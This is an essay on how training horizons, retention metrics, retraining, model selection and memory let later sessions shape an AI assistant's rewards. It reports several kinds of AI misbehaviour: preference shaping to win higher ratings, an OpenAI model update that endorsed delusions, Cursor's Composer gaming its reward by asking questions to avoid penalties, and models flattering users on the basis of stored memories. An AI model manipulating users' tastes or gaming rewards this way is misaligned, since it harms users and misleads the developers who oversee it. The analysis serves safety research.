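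Some coding agents keep a list of tasks and tick them off, which is another possible signal of when a task ends. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents did so in 1,211 of 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. But if ticking off the last item ended the episode, the agent would control where its own horizon ended.

Even a person reading the log can't always tell whether a task is over when a session ends. In *Search, Interrupted*, Agichtein, White and colleagues (2012) developed a model that outperformed human judges at predicting which search tasks people would resume. Developers who train on old logs can check whether the user came back, but a system that learns during use has to guess or wait to find out.

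### One invented week

Suppose the charity director uses an assistant as follows. The whole week is invented.

| Time | Thread | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00–10:00 | A | Outlines the annual report, pausing once to have a donor's email translated |
| Monday 21:00–21:15 | B | Practises Spanish |
| Tuesday 14:00–14:10 | C | Asks an agent to merge two donor lists, which takes it until 18:00 |
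| Tuesday 18:00–18:20 | C | Checks the merged list against the official totals, which match |
| Wednesday 9:00–9:20 | A | Adds the accounts to the report until the phone rings |
| Wednesday 10:15–11:00 | A | Continues the report |
| Wednesday 21:00–21:15 | B | Practises Spanish |
| Thursday 21:00–21:15 | B | Practises Spanish |
| Friday 10:00–11:00 | D | Finishes the report in a new thread and sends it to the trustees |

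Suppose also that the accounts push thread A into a second context window and that the agent uses three windows for the donor lists. She has filed threads A and D under "Annual report", B under "Spanish" and C under "Fundraising". The trustees will not approve the report until the following week.

| Rule | Episodes | Containing part of the report | Containing Spanish practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes without a message from her | 9 | 4 | 3 |
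| Change of goal, comparing each message with the current conversation | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Context window | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Thread end | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Declared project | 3, of which 1 has ended | 1 | 1 |
| Verified result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the timeout also counted the agent's activity, Tuesday afternoon would be one session and the total would fall to eight. The thread rule gives four episodes, which happens to match the number of purposes (the report, the email, the donor lists and the Spanish). But two of the episodes are wrong, because thread A mixes the report with the email and thread D contains only the report's final stage.

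Only the project rule keeps the work on the report together, but it also groups this week's Spanish practice with every later week's. An assistant that got her used to easy exercises on Monday could then collect better ratings for as long as she kept practising. The timeout prevents this by treating each practice session separately, but it also splits the work on the report into four parts.

A developer could apply the project rule to work that ends in a product and the timeout to everything else. Somebody would then have to decide which activities belong in which group, and mistakes in either direction would be harmful. The assistant would be a poor choice to decide this if its reward depended on the answer. For example, it could gain by keeping a project open while the user's changed tastes still led her to rate it highly.

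## Can later sessions affect training when the horizon ends earlier?

Even if every training episode ends exactly where the task or session does, later sessions can still affect the model, because the boundary limits only which rewards the learning algorithm adds up. Developers also decide how to compute each reward, how often to retrain, which version to release and whose ratings to collect. Gains from preference shaping can re-enter training through any of these decisions or through a technical setting in the algorithm. The episode that developers define may then be shorter than the span of consequences that affect training, which is the gap Carlsmith warned about.

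### Rewards that forecast later behaviour

Later sessions affect training most directly when the reward includes a forecast of them. In the charity director example, shaping her taste lowered the score by 1 in the first session and raised it by 0.5 in each later one. Suppose the horizon ends with the first session, but the developer adds a forecast of the next three sessions' scores to the first session's score. If the forecast is accurate, it adds 1.5 for shaping, which leaves a net gain of 0.5, the same as with a four-session horizon. The episode still ends after one session, and nothing in the training code would look unusual.

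The forecast doesn't have to be very good. Shaping becomes worthwhile once the forecast captures more than two-thirds of the later gain.

In practice, the most likely forecast of this kind is a retention metric. *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, by the company Kaon, argues for using one as a reward, with the stated aim of "earning the next session". It concerns AI companions, role-play and interactive fiction, and accepts that judging single replies works well enough for ordinary assistants. Kaon's reward includes how long users spend reading, whether they continue the chat and whether they return. Kaon also proposes a discount that depends on the real time between events and treats effects within a session differently from effects across sessions.

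Kaon reports that one experiment with these signals raised the number of messages sent by 22.7% and the share of new users still present after seven days by 14.6%. The company published these figures itself, without the underlying data. They suggest that training can raise retention, but they don't show whether users stayed because the stories improved or because they grew more dependent on the companion.

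Kaon has two safeguards that penalise padding. It gives credit for reading time only when a reply passes a separate quality check, and it withdraws a model if chats get longer while fewer users return. A model that changed users' tastes so that they came back more often could still pass both.

To detect whether a reward model is forecasting later sessions, a developer can check its training labels. If they include events after the session, later sessions can affect the score. Some late labels are legitimate because they concern the same task, such as the trustees' approval of the director's report a week after she sends it. To test the other late labels, the developer could train a second reward model on the same conversations with the later behaviour shuffled between users. If the two models' rankings of replies differ more than chance would explain, later behaviour is affecting the reward.

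### Repeated retraining

A system that chooses one step at a time can learn plans of many steps if its developers keep retraining it on its own results. Carroll and colleagues make this argument for recommender systems in an appendix. They consider a system with two parts. A predictor $\hat Q(s,a)$ estimates a long-term metric, such as how long the user will keep watching, if the system shows item $a$ in situation $s$. The policy then picks the item with the highest prediction. After each round of use, the developers train the predictor on the new data:

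$$\hat Q_i(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\text{metric} \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then follow } \pi_{i-1}\right] \qquad \pi_i(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q_i(s,a)$$

The metric depends on what the system does after the current choice, so data from policy $\pi_{i-1}$ measure the value of an action when that policy handles everything afterwards. In reinforcement learning, estimating this value is called policy evaluation. Choosing the action with the best estimate is called policy improvement, because the new policy does at least as well as the old one if the estimates are exact. Alternating the two steps is a standard way to find the policy with the best long-term result.

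A hypothetical two-step plan shows how this could produce preference shaping. In one session, the assistant can introduce the director to its preferred style, which lowers its reward by 1. If it follows up in the next session, her new taste adds 3 in total over the sessions after that. Without the follow-up, the introduction adds nothing. The original assistant takes either step only occasionally, through random variation.

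| Data from | Value of introducing the style | Value of following up | What the next version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | −1 | +3 | Follows up if she already knows the style |
| Second version | −1 + 3 = +2 | +3 | Introduces the style and follows up |

The third version carries out the whole plan, even though the system never looked ahead and compared plans. The second version's follow-ups made the introduction valuable, and the next round of data reflected that.

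But retraining doesn't extend the horizon by itself. If the metric in this example covered only the current session, introducing the style would be worth −1 in every round. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest one in its metrics. Their example is YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by predicted watch time for the session. By their argument, retraining could turn that one-step choice into planning up to the end of the session. To plan across sessions, the system would need a metric that spans sessions, such as retention.

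The result also depends on several assumptions. The predictions must have low error, which requires data on actions the current policy rarely takes. Users and content must behave similarly from one round to the next. The deployed system must also resemble the simple procedure, whereas real recommenders filter and reorder items to add variety. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that researchers have yet to study how much they weaken the effect. They offer an argument but no experiment, so their work shows only that retraining can have this effect under good conditions.

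Developers can look for the effect by saving every version of the assistant and testing each with simulated users who respond to a plan like the one above. If retraining is building the plan, the first move should become more common from one version to the next. For comparison, they can repeat the process with a metric that stops at the end of the session.

### Selection among models

Developers usually produce several candidate models and keep the best. Choosing among them is also a form of optimisation, and it can reward behaviour that the training of each candidate did not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive, for instance by making users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive for such behaviour hidden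 when the behaviour would improve performance but the learner doesn't learn it, and revealed when the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training.

They built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to see which training procedures reveal the incentive. In one, the learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
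|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and costs 1 at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation here has the same structure as preference shaping, since it accepts a loss now in return for a larger gain later. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which means that only the present reward counts and a learner passes the test if it defects.

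Learners passed the test under ordinary training. The results changed with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the surviving learners often cooperated, even though the reward and the discount factor stayed the same.

The replacement procedure scored each learner only on its latest reward, but the learners still cooperated when it ran after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated just before, so it is already receiving the benefit. A comparison of current performance can therefore reward earlier actions that improved it. If two assistants have each served their own users for a month, comparing only today's ratings still favours the one that has made its users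 easier to please.

Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero and no population. Apart from occasional random moves, the learner tended to repeat its last action, so the rewards it saw for cooperating mostly came when it had also cooperated the step before. This happened only from a starting condition the researchers set up for the purpose, but it shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

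One proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from each one's investment. Suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own copy, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector −0.5, so selection keeps the cooperator. If they change places after every move, the cooperator always arrives where the defector has just been and earns −1, while the defector earns 0.5, so selection keeps the defector.

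Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. No Q-learning run with swapping became mostly cooperative.

Context swapping did not work in a toy news recommender where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations visited more often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it suits this setting poorly because the copies diverge, and what works for one population of users may fail for another.

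Developers of assistants could try a similar swap in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups of users. Such tests often keep each user on one version throughout, so a version's score can benefit from how it has changed its users. If versions were assigned at random for each session, some of that benefit would go to other versions. The developers would have to compare versions only on how each session went, since a score for whether users returned would make later sessions count again. The swap would also be less effective if the director had come to prefer a style that only one version writes, because that version would benefit whenever she was assigned to it again. Real users would also diverge, as the populations did in the toy recommender.

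### What decided a ChatGPT update in 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later because it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Return rates appear to have influenced the release. According to a New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

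Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the same investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when the tests showed that users kept coming back.

In its own explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI didn't mention return rates in that statement. It also seems to have described the opposite problem, since the horizon in its account was too short, whereas a return rate depends on what users do after the session.

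Both accounts can be true. Whether a user returns the next day depends on more than one conversation, but her return comes too early to show whether she will regret the advice six months later. Measuring next-day return can therefore reward habits that form quickly and miss harm that develops slowly, combining a weakness of long horizons with a weakness of short ones.

The case supports the claim that return rates can influence which model a company releases. It doesn't show that HH changed anyone's preferences, because users may have enjoyed flattery from the start. The account of the decision rests largely on employees' recollections. The commercial pressure continued. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a target, reported by the New York Times, to raise daily active users 5% by the end of 2025. That number depends partly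 on how often existing users return, but a company-wide target doesn't necessarily determine which model the company chooses.

Companies can also select reward signals by their effect on retention. In another Kaon experiment, the reward model compared signals such as reading speed between earlier and later parts of the same session. The reward used no data from later sessions, but seven-day retention rose by 2.3%. If a developer tries many session-length rewards and keeps those that raise retention, later sessions influence the training even though none of the rewards measures them.

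To detect this kind of selection, a developer needs records of which measurements decided each release. The developer could then measure preference shaping in every candidate before choosing one and check, over several releases, whether the chosen candidates shape preferences more than the rejected ones. The developer could also rank the candidates using only first sessions with new users, then rank them again with later sessions included. If a different candidate comes first, the cause may be preference shaping, or it may be real help that takes more than one session to show.

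### Values carried past a time limit

Sometimes the boundary is present in the code, but the algorithm treats it as a pause. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function $\hat v(s)$, which estimates how much reward will follow from state $s$. Using this estimate in place of rewards the learner hasn't yet seen is called bootstrapping. When an episode reaches its last step, the algorithm can either count only the final reward $r$ or add the estimated value of the state $s'$ in which the episode stopped:

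$$y_{\text{end}} = r \qquad\qquad y_{\text{pause}} = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Suppose the director's session stops just after the assistant has changed her taste, and the value function estimates that a user with the new taste will bring 1.5 more in future reward. Under the first formula, changing her taste still earns −1. Under the second, it earns about +0.5 if the discount factor is near 1. A retention reward gives the same result, but here nobody had to choose a retention metric.

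In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues recommend the second formula when the task has no natural end and the time limit is only there to give the learner varied experience. For example, a robot learning to walk should keep walking after the time limit used in training. In one of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 time steps and learned to hop for at least a million. In another, a training limit of 50 time steps usually left time to push a cube to one target, but the learner could reach several targets in tests of 1,000 time steps.

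These results are useful for robotics and a warning for the proposal, because they show that short episodes can teach behaviour with a much longer horizon. They all come from grid puzzles and simulated physical control, with no users involved. For the same thing to happen in an assistant, the value function would have to learn how much reward to expect from users whose tastes have changed. It could learn this from other episodes that begin with such users, if their messages or the assistant's memory reveal the change. If all training users arrive with their original tastes and the state contains no information about those tastes, the value function will have little basis for estimating how a change would affect later reward.

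Counting only the final reward at the limit doesn't completely remove the problem. Pardo and colleagues describe a grid with rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners and a limit of three steps. A learner that didn't know how much time remained headed for the nearest reward even when it was out of reach. It had visited the same squares with different amounts of time left and mixed these cases in its estimates, so it assigned value to squares from which it could no longer collect the reward. An assistant that can't tell the start of a session from the end could similarly overestimate the benefit of changing a user's taste late in the session.

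Algorithms that use the complete return from each episode avoid this leakage, as long as the return stops at the boundary. For example, the best method in UserRL scored each attempt as a whole.

One of Pardo and colleagues' small problems could test whether an algorithm treats a time limit as a true end or a pause. The learner gets no reward for waiting and a reward of 1 for jumping, but it loses 1 at every step after the jump. If the limit is a true end, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. If the algorithm treats the limit as a pause, with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted rewards after the jump total −100, so jumping at the last step is worth $1 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -98$. A learner that is given the time remaining should therefore jump at the last step if the limit is treated as a true end and never jump if it is treated as a pause.

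A developer might still want the pause, because it discourages misleading closing replies, but it also gives credit for later gains from preference shaping.

The quickest way to check whether training carries values past the limit is to read the code, since published descriptions may not mention it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, found that doing so significantly improved results in some environments, and warned that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

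### Ratings from users who have already changed

Even if no reward or estimate crosses the boundary, later sessions can still affect training through the people who supply the ratings. One version of an assistant may change its users' tastes by accident. Those users then rate the next version, and training with a horizon of one session, or even one reply, rewards that version for satisfying their tastes as they now are.

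Suppose users with their original tastes rate a plainly written report 6 and the assistant's easy style 5. Users who have got used to the easy style rate the plain report 5 and the easy one 8. If a share $p$ of raters has changed, the average ratings are:

$$\text{plain} = 6 - p \qquad\qquad \text{easy} = 5 + 3p$$

The easy style scores higher once more than a quarter of the raters have changed. At 20%, the plain report leads by 5.8 to 5.6. At 30%, the easy one leads by 5.9 to 5.7. Training then makes the easy style more common, more users get used to it, and its lead grows. No version gets more reward by changing its own users, because only later versions benefit. There need not be an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

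Collecting fresh ratings doesn't necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues note that if a system has changed someone's preferences, she may ask to keep the new ones. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will want more of them, and each new reward model will be trained on ratings that reflect this.

Users who dislike the assistant also leave, so more of the remaining ratings come from people who like it. In Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender, a nearly even mix of ten user types usually narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Because they built the environment so that recommendations would change who visited and what visitors liked, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength among real people.

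To detect this drift, developers could have long-standing users and newcomers rate the same replies at regular intervals. A widening gap would show that the raters no longer represent people who haven't used the assistant, but it would not show why. Following the same people from their first session would help to separate changed tastes from the departure of dissatisfied users, and a randomly chosen group with delayed access would show how tastes develop without the assistant. Experienced users may also rate some replies lower because they have become better at spotting mistakes, and developers should not correct for that part of the gap.

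### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions before release. At that maximum rate, a programmer who worked on one project for 70 days could encounter more than 300 versions.

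Jackson and colleagues work at this speed because they want the data to come from the same model they are training. Older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes, but they don't give a formula for the reward, define its horizon, specify how long an edit has to survive or mention retention. They say that Composer currently receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which suggests a horizon shorter than most projects and often within one session.

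If the reward stops there, Carroll and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect frequent retraining to create plans across many sessions. If the reward depended on whether code survived for a month, the effective horizon could be a month. The drift in ratings can happen without such a metric, because each new version learns from programmers who have already worked with earlier ones. Code has some protection against this drift, since a failing program keeps failing whatever the programmer has come to like, but judgments of readability and style depend more on taste.

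Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that raising a reward which accurately captures what users want must produce a better model. This argument doesn't hold if the model changes what users want.

Cursor also reports that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. An assistant trained on live use can therefore learn to ask questions to avoid penalties rather than to help the user.

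The company expects agents to work for hours between messages, and is adapting the loop to feedback that comes less often but covers a complete result. This would move the horizon towards the end of the task and make it more important to know whether the reward for one result includes anything from the next.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Checking each part separately can miss an effect that several parts produce together, for example when the developer retrains on a metric that also decides which version to release. To test for this, the developer could run the whole process, including the reward model, retraining and selection, with simulated users. The test would include an action like the one in the director example, with a loss of 1 in the first session and a gain of $g$ in each later one, and would be repeated with $g$ set to 0, 0.5 and 5. If later sessions don't affect training,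 the assistant should take the action equally often in all three cases. A rate that rises with $g$ would show that some part of the process lets later sessions affect training. Switching off one part at a time, for instance by choosing the released version at random, would help to find out which.

A negative result may only mean that the model lacked the ability to exploit the incentive or had bad luck. As a comparison, the developer should also train with a four-session horizon and $g$ at 5, and confirm that the action does become common. In Krueger and colleagues' recommender, only the more accurate learners exploited the incentive, which is a reason to repeat the test with each more capable model.

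## What is lost when collaboration spans many sessions?

If a developer closes all of those routes, nothing that happens after the session affects training. Training then stops rewarding preference shaping, but it also stops rewarding help that is useful only when the user comes back. Such help is valuable. In one experiment, an assistant that kept notes between sessions solved nearly five more problems in every hundred, and its simulated users corrected it about a third less often. But the gain came from the notes alone, without any training on how later sessions went, so ending the horizon early may sacrifice much less than the value of long collaboration suggests.

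### Help that pays off after the session

The charity director's assistant could do several things on Monday that would mostly help her later:

| Behaviour | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how she likes to work | Asking whether she always wants the figures before the text | In every later report |
| Recording decisions | Noting that the trustees agreed to leave out legacies, and why | On Wednesday, and again next year |
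| Leaving work she can resume | Ending the chat with a list of open points | On Wednesday |
| Teaching a shared convention | Suggesting a question mark beside every unchecked figure | In every later draft |

Each of these takes a few minutes that she would rather spend on the outline. If the horizon ends with Monday's session, the reward includes those minutes but none of the time they save, so training discourages all four.

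Ending the horizon with the task recovers part of the loss. The list of open points and the note about legacies help finish the same report, so their benefit counts. Knowing her general preferences for reports and the convention about question marks remains useful after the report is finished, but a horizon that ends with the task excludes that later benefit.

An assistant can also write its notes after the user has closed the chat, which takes none of the user's time. The notes then don't affect a reward that covers only the session, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing them, and the developer can instruct it to. But training doesn't correct bad notes either.

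### Learning a preference can pay exactly what changing one pays

In the earlier example, steering the director towards the assistant's preferred style lowered reward by 1 in the first session and raised it by 0.5 in each later one. Now suppose the assistant instead asks her about a lasting preference and stores the answer. The question interrupts her, which lowers reward by 1, but she has one less thing to correct in each later session, which raises reward by 0.5 each time. Asking therefore yields the same total reward as steering at any horizon, and both become worthwhile only when the horizon reaches four sessions.

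Discounting doesn't help. Any rule based on time alone gives each session $k$ some weight $w_k$. A boundary after the first session sets every later weight to 0, and a discount makes the weights shrink gradually. Whatever the weights are, both behaviours are worth

$$-w_1 + 0.5\,(w_2 + w_3 + \dots)$$

so no choice of weights makes one worthwhile and the other not.

Researchers who train agents over repeated attempts at a task want later attempts to carry large weights. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents, splits the return into a part from the current episode and a part from later episodes, which it discounts by a factor $\gamma$ per episode. If each session counts as an episode, ending the horizon at the session boundary sets $\gamma$ to 0. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses a similar discount and explains that a larger value encourages more early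 exploration, because later attempts can use what the agent finds out. Asking the director about her preferences is a form of this exploration. If the sessions continue indefinitely, asking her and steering her both become worthwhile once $\gamma$ exceeds two-thirds.

Real gains needn't match so exactly. If the director has six more chapters to write on Monday, knowing that she wants the figures first may save more than 1 before she closes the chat, and a session boundary then rewards the question. If asking produced a net gain after two sessions and steering only after four, a horizon of three sessions would reward asking and discourage steering. But steering can also produce gains sooner. The note about legacies may save an hour of argument only when next year's report is due, long after a change of taste has started to help. A boundary works only where learning about users brings gains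 sooner than changing them does, and the experiments below measure only the learning.

### Twenty sessions with the same user

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an assistant gains by learning how its users like to work. The study used 100 simulated users, each with a persona and three interaction preferences, such as for bullet points, blunt answers or one small step at a time. Each user brought the assistant 20 problems from each of five question sets (two in mathematics and one each in logic, general knowledge and medicine), one problem per session.

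Only the user could see the problem, so the assistant had to find out what it was. The user kept a draft answer and updated it only when a reply was helpful and followed all three preferences. After any other reply, the user stated the preference and refused to go on until the assistant complied. A session ended when the user was satisfied or after ten turns.

After each session, the assistant reread the conversation and updated its memory, a set of notes on the user's preferences and how to satisfy them. It received these notes in its instructions at the start of the next session, and at each turn a language model picked out the relevant ones and showed them to the assistant again.

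Mehri and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two small models to write better notes. These are the averages over all five question sets:

| Model | Version | Problems solved (%) | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No memory | 36.21 | 2.67 | 14.81 |
| | Memory | 35.18 | 2.62 | 14.70 |
| | Memory, trained notes | 39.64 | 2.01 | 14.02 |
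| Llama-3.1-8B | No memory | 34.04 | 2.63 | 15.65 |
| | Memory | 35.51 | 2.11 | 14.91 |
| | Memory, trained notes | 36.75 | 1.85 | 14.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No memory | 42.35 | 3.00 | 15.42 |
| | Memory | 45.47 | 2.65 | 14.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No memory | 41.78 | 2.98 | 15.96 |
| | Memory | 46.38 | 1.96 | 14.53 |

Memory helped three of the four models without training. The fourth, Qwen, had a slightly lower solve rate with its own notes than without them, but 3.43 points higher after training, which suggests that the quality of the notes matters a good deal.

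The kind of information in the notes also mattered. Notes on how to work with the user raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate by 4.60 points, while Mem0, an existing memory system that tends to store facts from the conversation, raised it by 1.49. Giving that model the full text of all earlier sessions lowered its success rate on the medical questions from 45.84% to 44.05%. These histories averaged about 21,700 tokens by the end, compared with 216 for the notes, and the model often lost track of the conversation.

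For the largest model, corrections and conversation length improved fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. The benefits of learning therefore came early enough here that a horizon of a few sessions could include them.

The benefit is probably smaller for real users than for the simulated ones. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real person who prefers bullet points can still learn something from a paragraph, but the simulated users learned nothing until the format was right. The 70-billion-parameter model also played the users, so it was on both sides of the conversation in its own tests.

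### A reward that stays inside the session

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same job and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here the job was to write notes on one finished conversation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the user's messages in that conversation that stated a preference, and $\rho$ the notes. The reward was

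$$R(\rho, \varepsilon) = R_{\text{coverage}}(\rho, \varepsilon) + R_{\text{format}}(\rho)$$

For the coverage term, a language model scored the notes from 0 to 3 on whether they captured every stated preference, gave usable advice and invented nothing. The format term rewarded well-structured output.

The notes exist to improve later sessions, but this reward depends only on the conversation that has just ended. Mehri and colleagues decided in advance that complete and accurate notes would help, much as SpeakRL rewarded good clarifying questions without waiting for the result. They could do this because the user had stated every preference the notes were meant to contain.

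The results don't show how much this reward contributed. Before the reinforcement learning, the two small models had supervised training on data from sessions played by the 70-billion-parameter model, and there are no results for that stage alone. Some of the improvement in the "trained notes" rows may come from imitating the larger model.

The experiment also leaves out asking questions, the part of learning a preference that takes up the user's time. Its users stated a preference whenever a reply violated it, so the assistant never had to decide whether a question was worth the interruption. The reward trained it to write down what users told it, which takes none of their time, and gave it no incentive to ask about anything they had left unsaid.

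### Nineteen people, three sessions

Mehri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 19 volunteers from computing and electrical engineering. Each completed three consecutive sessions with and without memory, once on coding alone and once on a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The researchers assigned the preferences, such as seeing a plan before any detail, and participants could add their own.

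| Third session | Messages (mean) | Satisfaction out of 5 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 6.26 | 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 10.05 | 2.63 |
| Mixed, with memory | 4.68 | 4.26 |
| Mixed, without memory | 7.05 | 2.53 |

In the first session, the assistants with and without memory scored about the same, though in coding the one without memory was slightly ahead (3.79 against 3.42). Much of the later gap opened because people became less satisfied when they had to repeat themselves. The pattern was the same in mixed tasks, where scores fell from 3.37 to 2.53 without memory and rose from 3.63 to 4.26 with it.

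Some participants said that the assistant followed their preferences better when they restated them than when it relied on its notes, and that it felt less personal when the kind of work changed. The study took each person about an hour and a half, so it can't show whether notes still help after a month, or whether people would bother to enforce preferences they hadn't been assigned.

### Which session deserves the credit?

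A developer who wants later sessions to count toward the reward has to work out which earlier action helped. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the assistant writes to memory in some sessions and answers questions from it in others. Each writing session receives the average success of all the answers, plus a smaller reward for correct tool use. If the assistant answers 60% of the questions correctly, every writing session gets 0.6 from the answers, including those that stored nothing useful.

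*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with comparing attempts as GRPO does. The comparison is fair only if the attempts face the same situation. What the assistant writes to memory in one session becomes part of its situation in the next, so two attempts that begin alike soon stop being comparable.

Suppose an assistant makes two attempts at the same series of sessions. In the fifth session of each, it stores the same accurate note about the trustees' decision on legacies. In the ninth session of the second attempt, it overwrites the note by mistake. At the end, it can answer a question about the decision only in the first attempt, so the first attempt scores 1 and the second scores 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the fifth session gets +1 in one attempt and −1 in the other for an identical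 note. Mistakes before the fifth session can distort the comparison in the same way.

Yan and colleagues' method keeps the comparison of whole attempts and adds one between single sessions. Let $M_t$ be the memory just after session $t$, $M_T$ the memory after the last session, and $Q_t$ the questions whose answers appeared in session $t$. The two rewards are

$$r_t^{\text{global}} = R(M_T, Q_t) \qquad\qquad r_t^{\text{local}} = R(M_t, Q_t)$$

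where $R$ measures how well a separate model answers the questions from that memory, minus a penalty if the memory grows too large. For the local reward, the procedure goes back to the memory as it stood before session $t$, runs only that session several times and compares the results. Since every run starts from the same memory and ends before anything can overwrite it, differences in the score come from what the assistant did in that session. In the example, both versions of the note on legacies would score 1.

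A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on two long conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of multi-session dialogues, and tested on others from that collection. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of the necessary evidence that was never stored in memory or was later lost from it.

| Training | F1 | Evidence missing (%) |
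|---|---|---|
| Global and local rewards | 49.67 | 6.72 |
| Global reward only (GRPO) | 46.62 | 10.20 |
| Both rewards, starting at 32 sessions | 24.12 | 46.50 |

With an untrained memory, F1 was 30.6. Training with the global reward, whose horizon covers up to 32 sessions, raised it by 16 points, and adding the local reward raised it by three more. The 16 points may not be due to the long horizon, because the local reward, which tests each session's notes immediately, might have achieved most of the same gain by itself. Yan and colleagues don't report training with the local reward alone.

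The bottom row shows how hard it is to train over long horizons. The successful versions started with up to 8 sessions, then moved to 16 and then 32. When training started at 32, validation F1 reached 47 and then fell to 27, as early memory mistakes spread through later sessions.

The 2026 paper *Learning What to Remember* extends this idea with a method that credits each change to the memory with the difference it makes over all the remaining sessions, compared with what would have happened without it. This is closest to what the director's assistant would need to learn that a note about legacies is useful a year later.

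Yan and colleagues' dialogues are fixed records, and the assistant is rewarded for answering questions about them. The reward therefore crosses session boundaries without giving the assistant a user to influence. Because no real user is involved, the results don't show how much a reward based on a real user's later sessions would add.

### Memory without reinforcement learning

Assistants can learn to carry information across sessions without any reward. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns each session into a fixed-size block of numbers and merges it into a running memory. A decoder then converts this memory into small adjustments to the language model's weights, so the model can use information about a user without rereading any text. A small gate learns from questions with known answers how much of the old memory to keep at each merge.

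This gated method scored 85.52% on PERMA, which tests whether models keep up with a user's preferences over many sessions. That was 12.98 points higher than giving the same model the entire history as text, and 25.17 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. With a fixed rule for merging sessions instead of the gate, the best score was only 54.21%.

The approach lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 81.70% to 77.89%. It also stores what the assistant believes about a user as a block of numbers, which she can't read. Training requires correct answers, which Zhao and colleagues had because the benchmark records what each user prefers. No such record exists for the director.

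### What memory costs

Remembering a user can also make an assistant worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of stored facts about a user, followed by a new question. In 200 cases, the list contained facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the model failed if it let them affect the answer. In another 200, the list included the user's beliefs or self-image, and the model failed if it deferred to them on a question that called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 cases tested whether the model used relevant memories.

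| Failure | Median of 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated memories affect the answer | 53% | 4% | 91% |
| Memories lead to flattery or undue agreement | 97.8% | 59% | 100% |
| Relevant memories go unused or only partly used | 16.5% | 2% | 59% |

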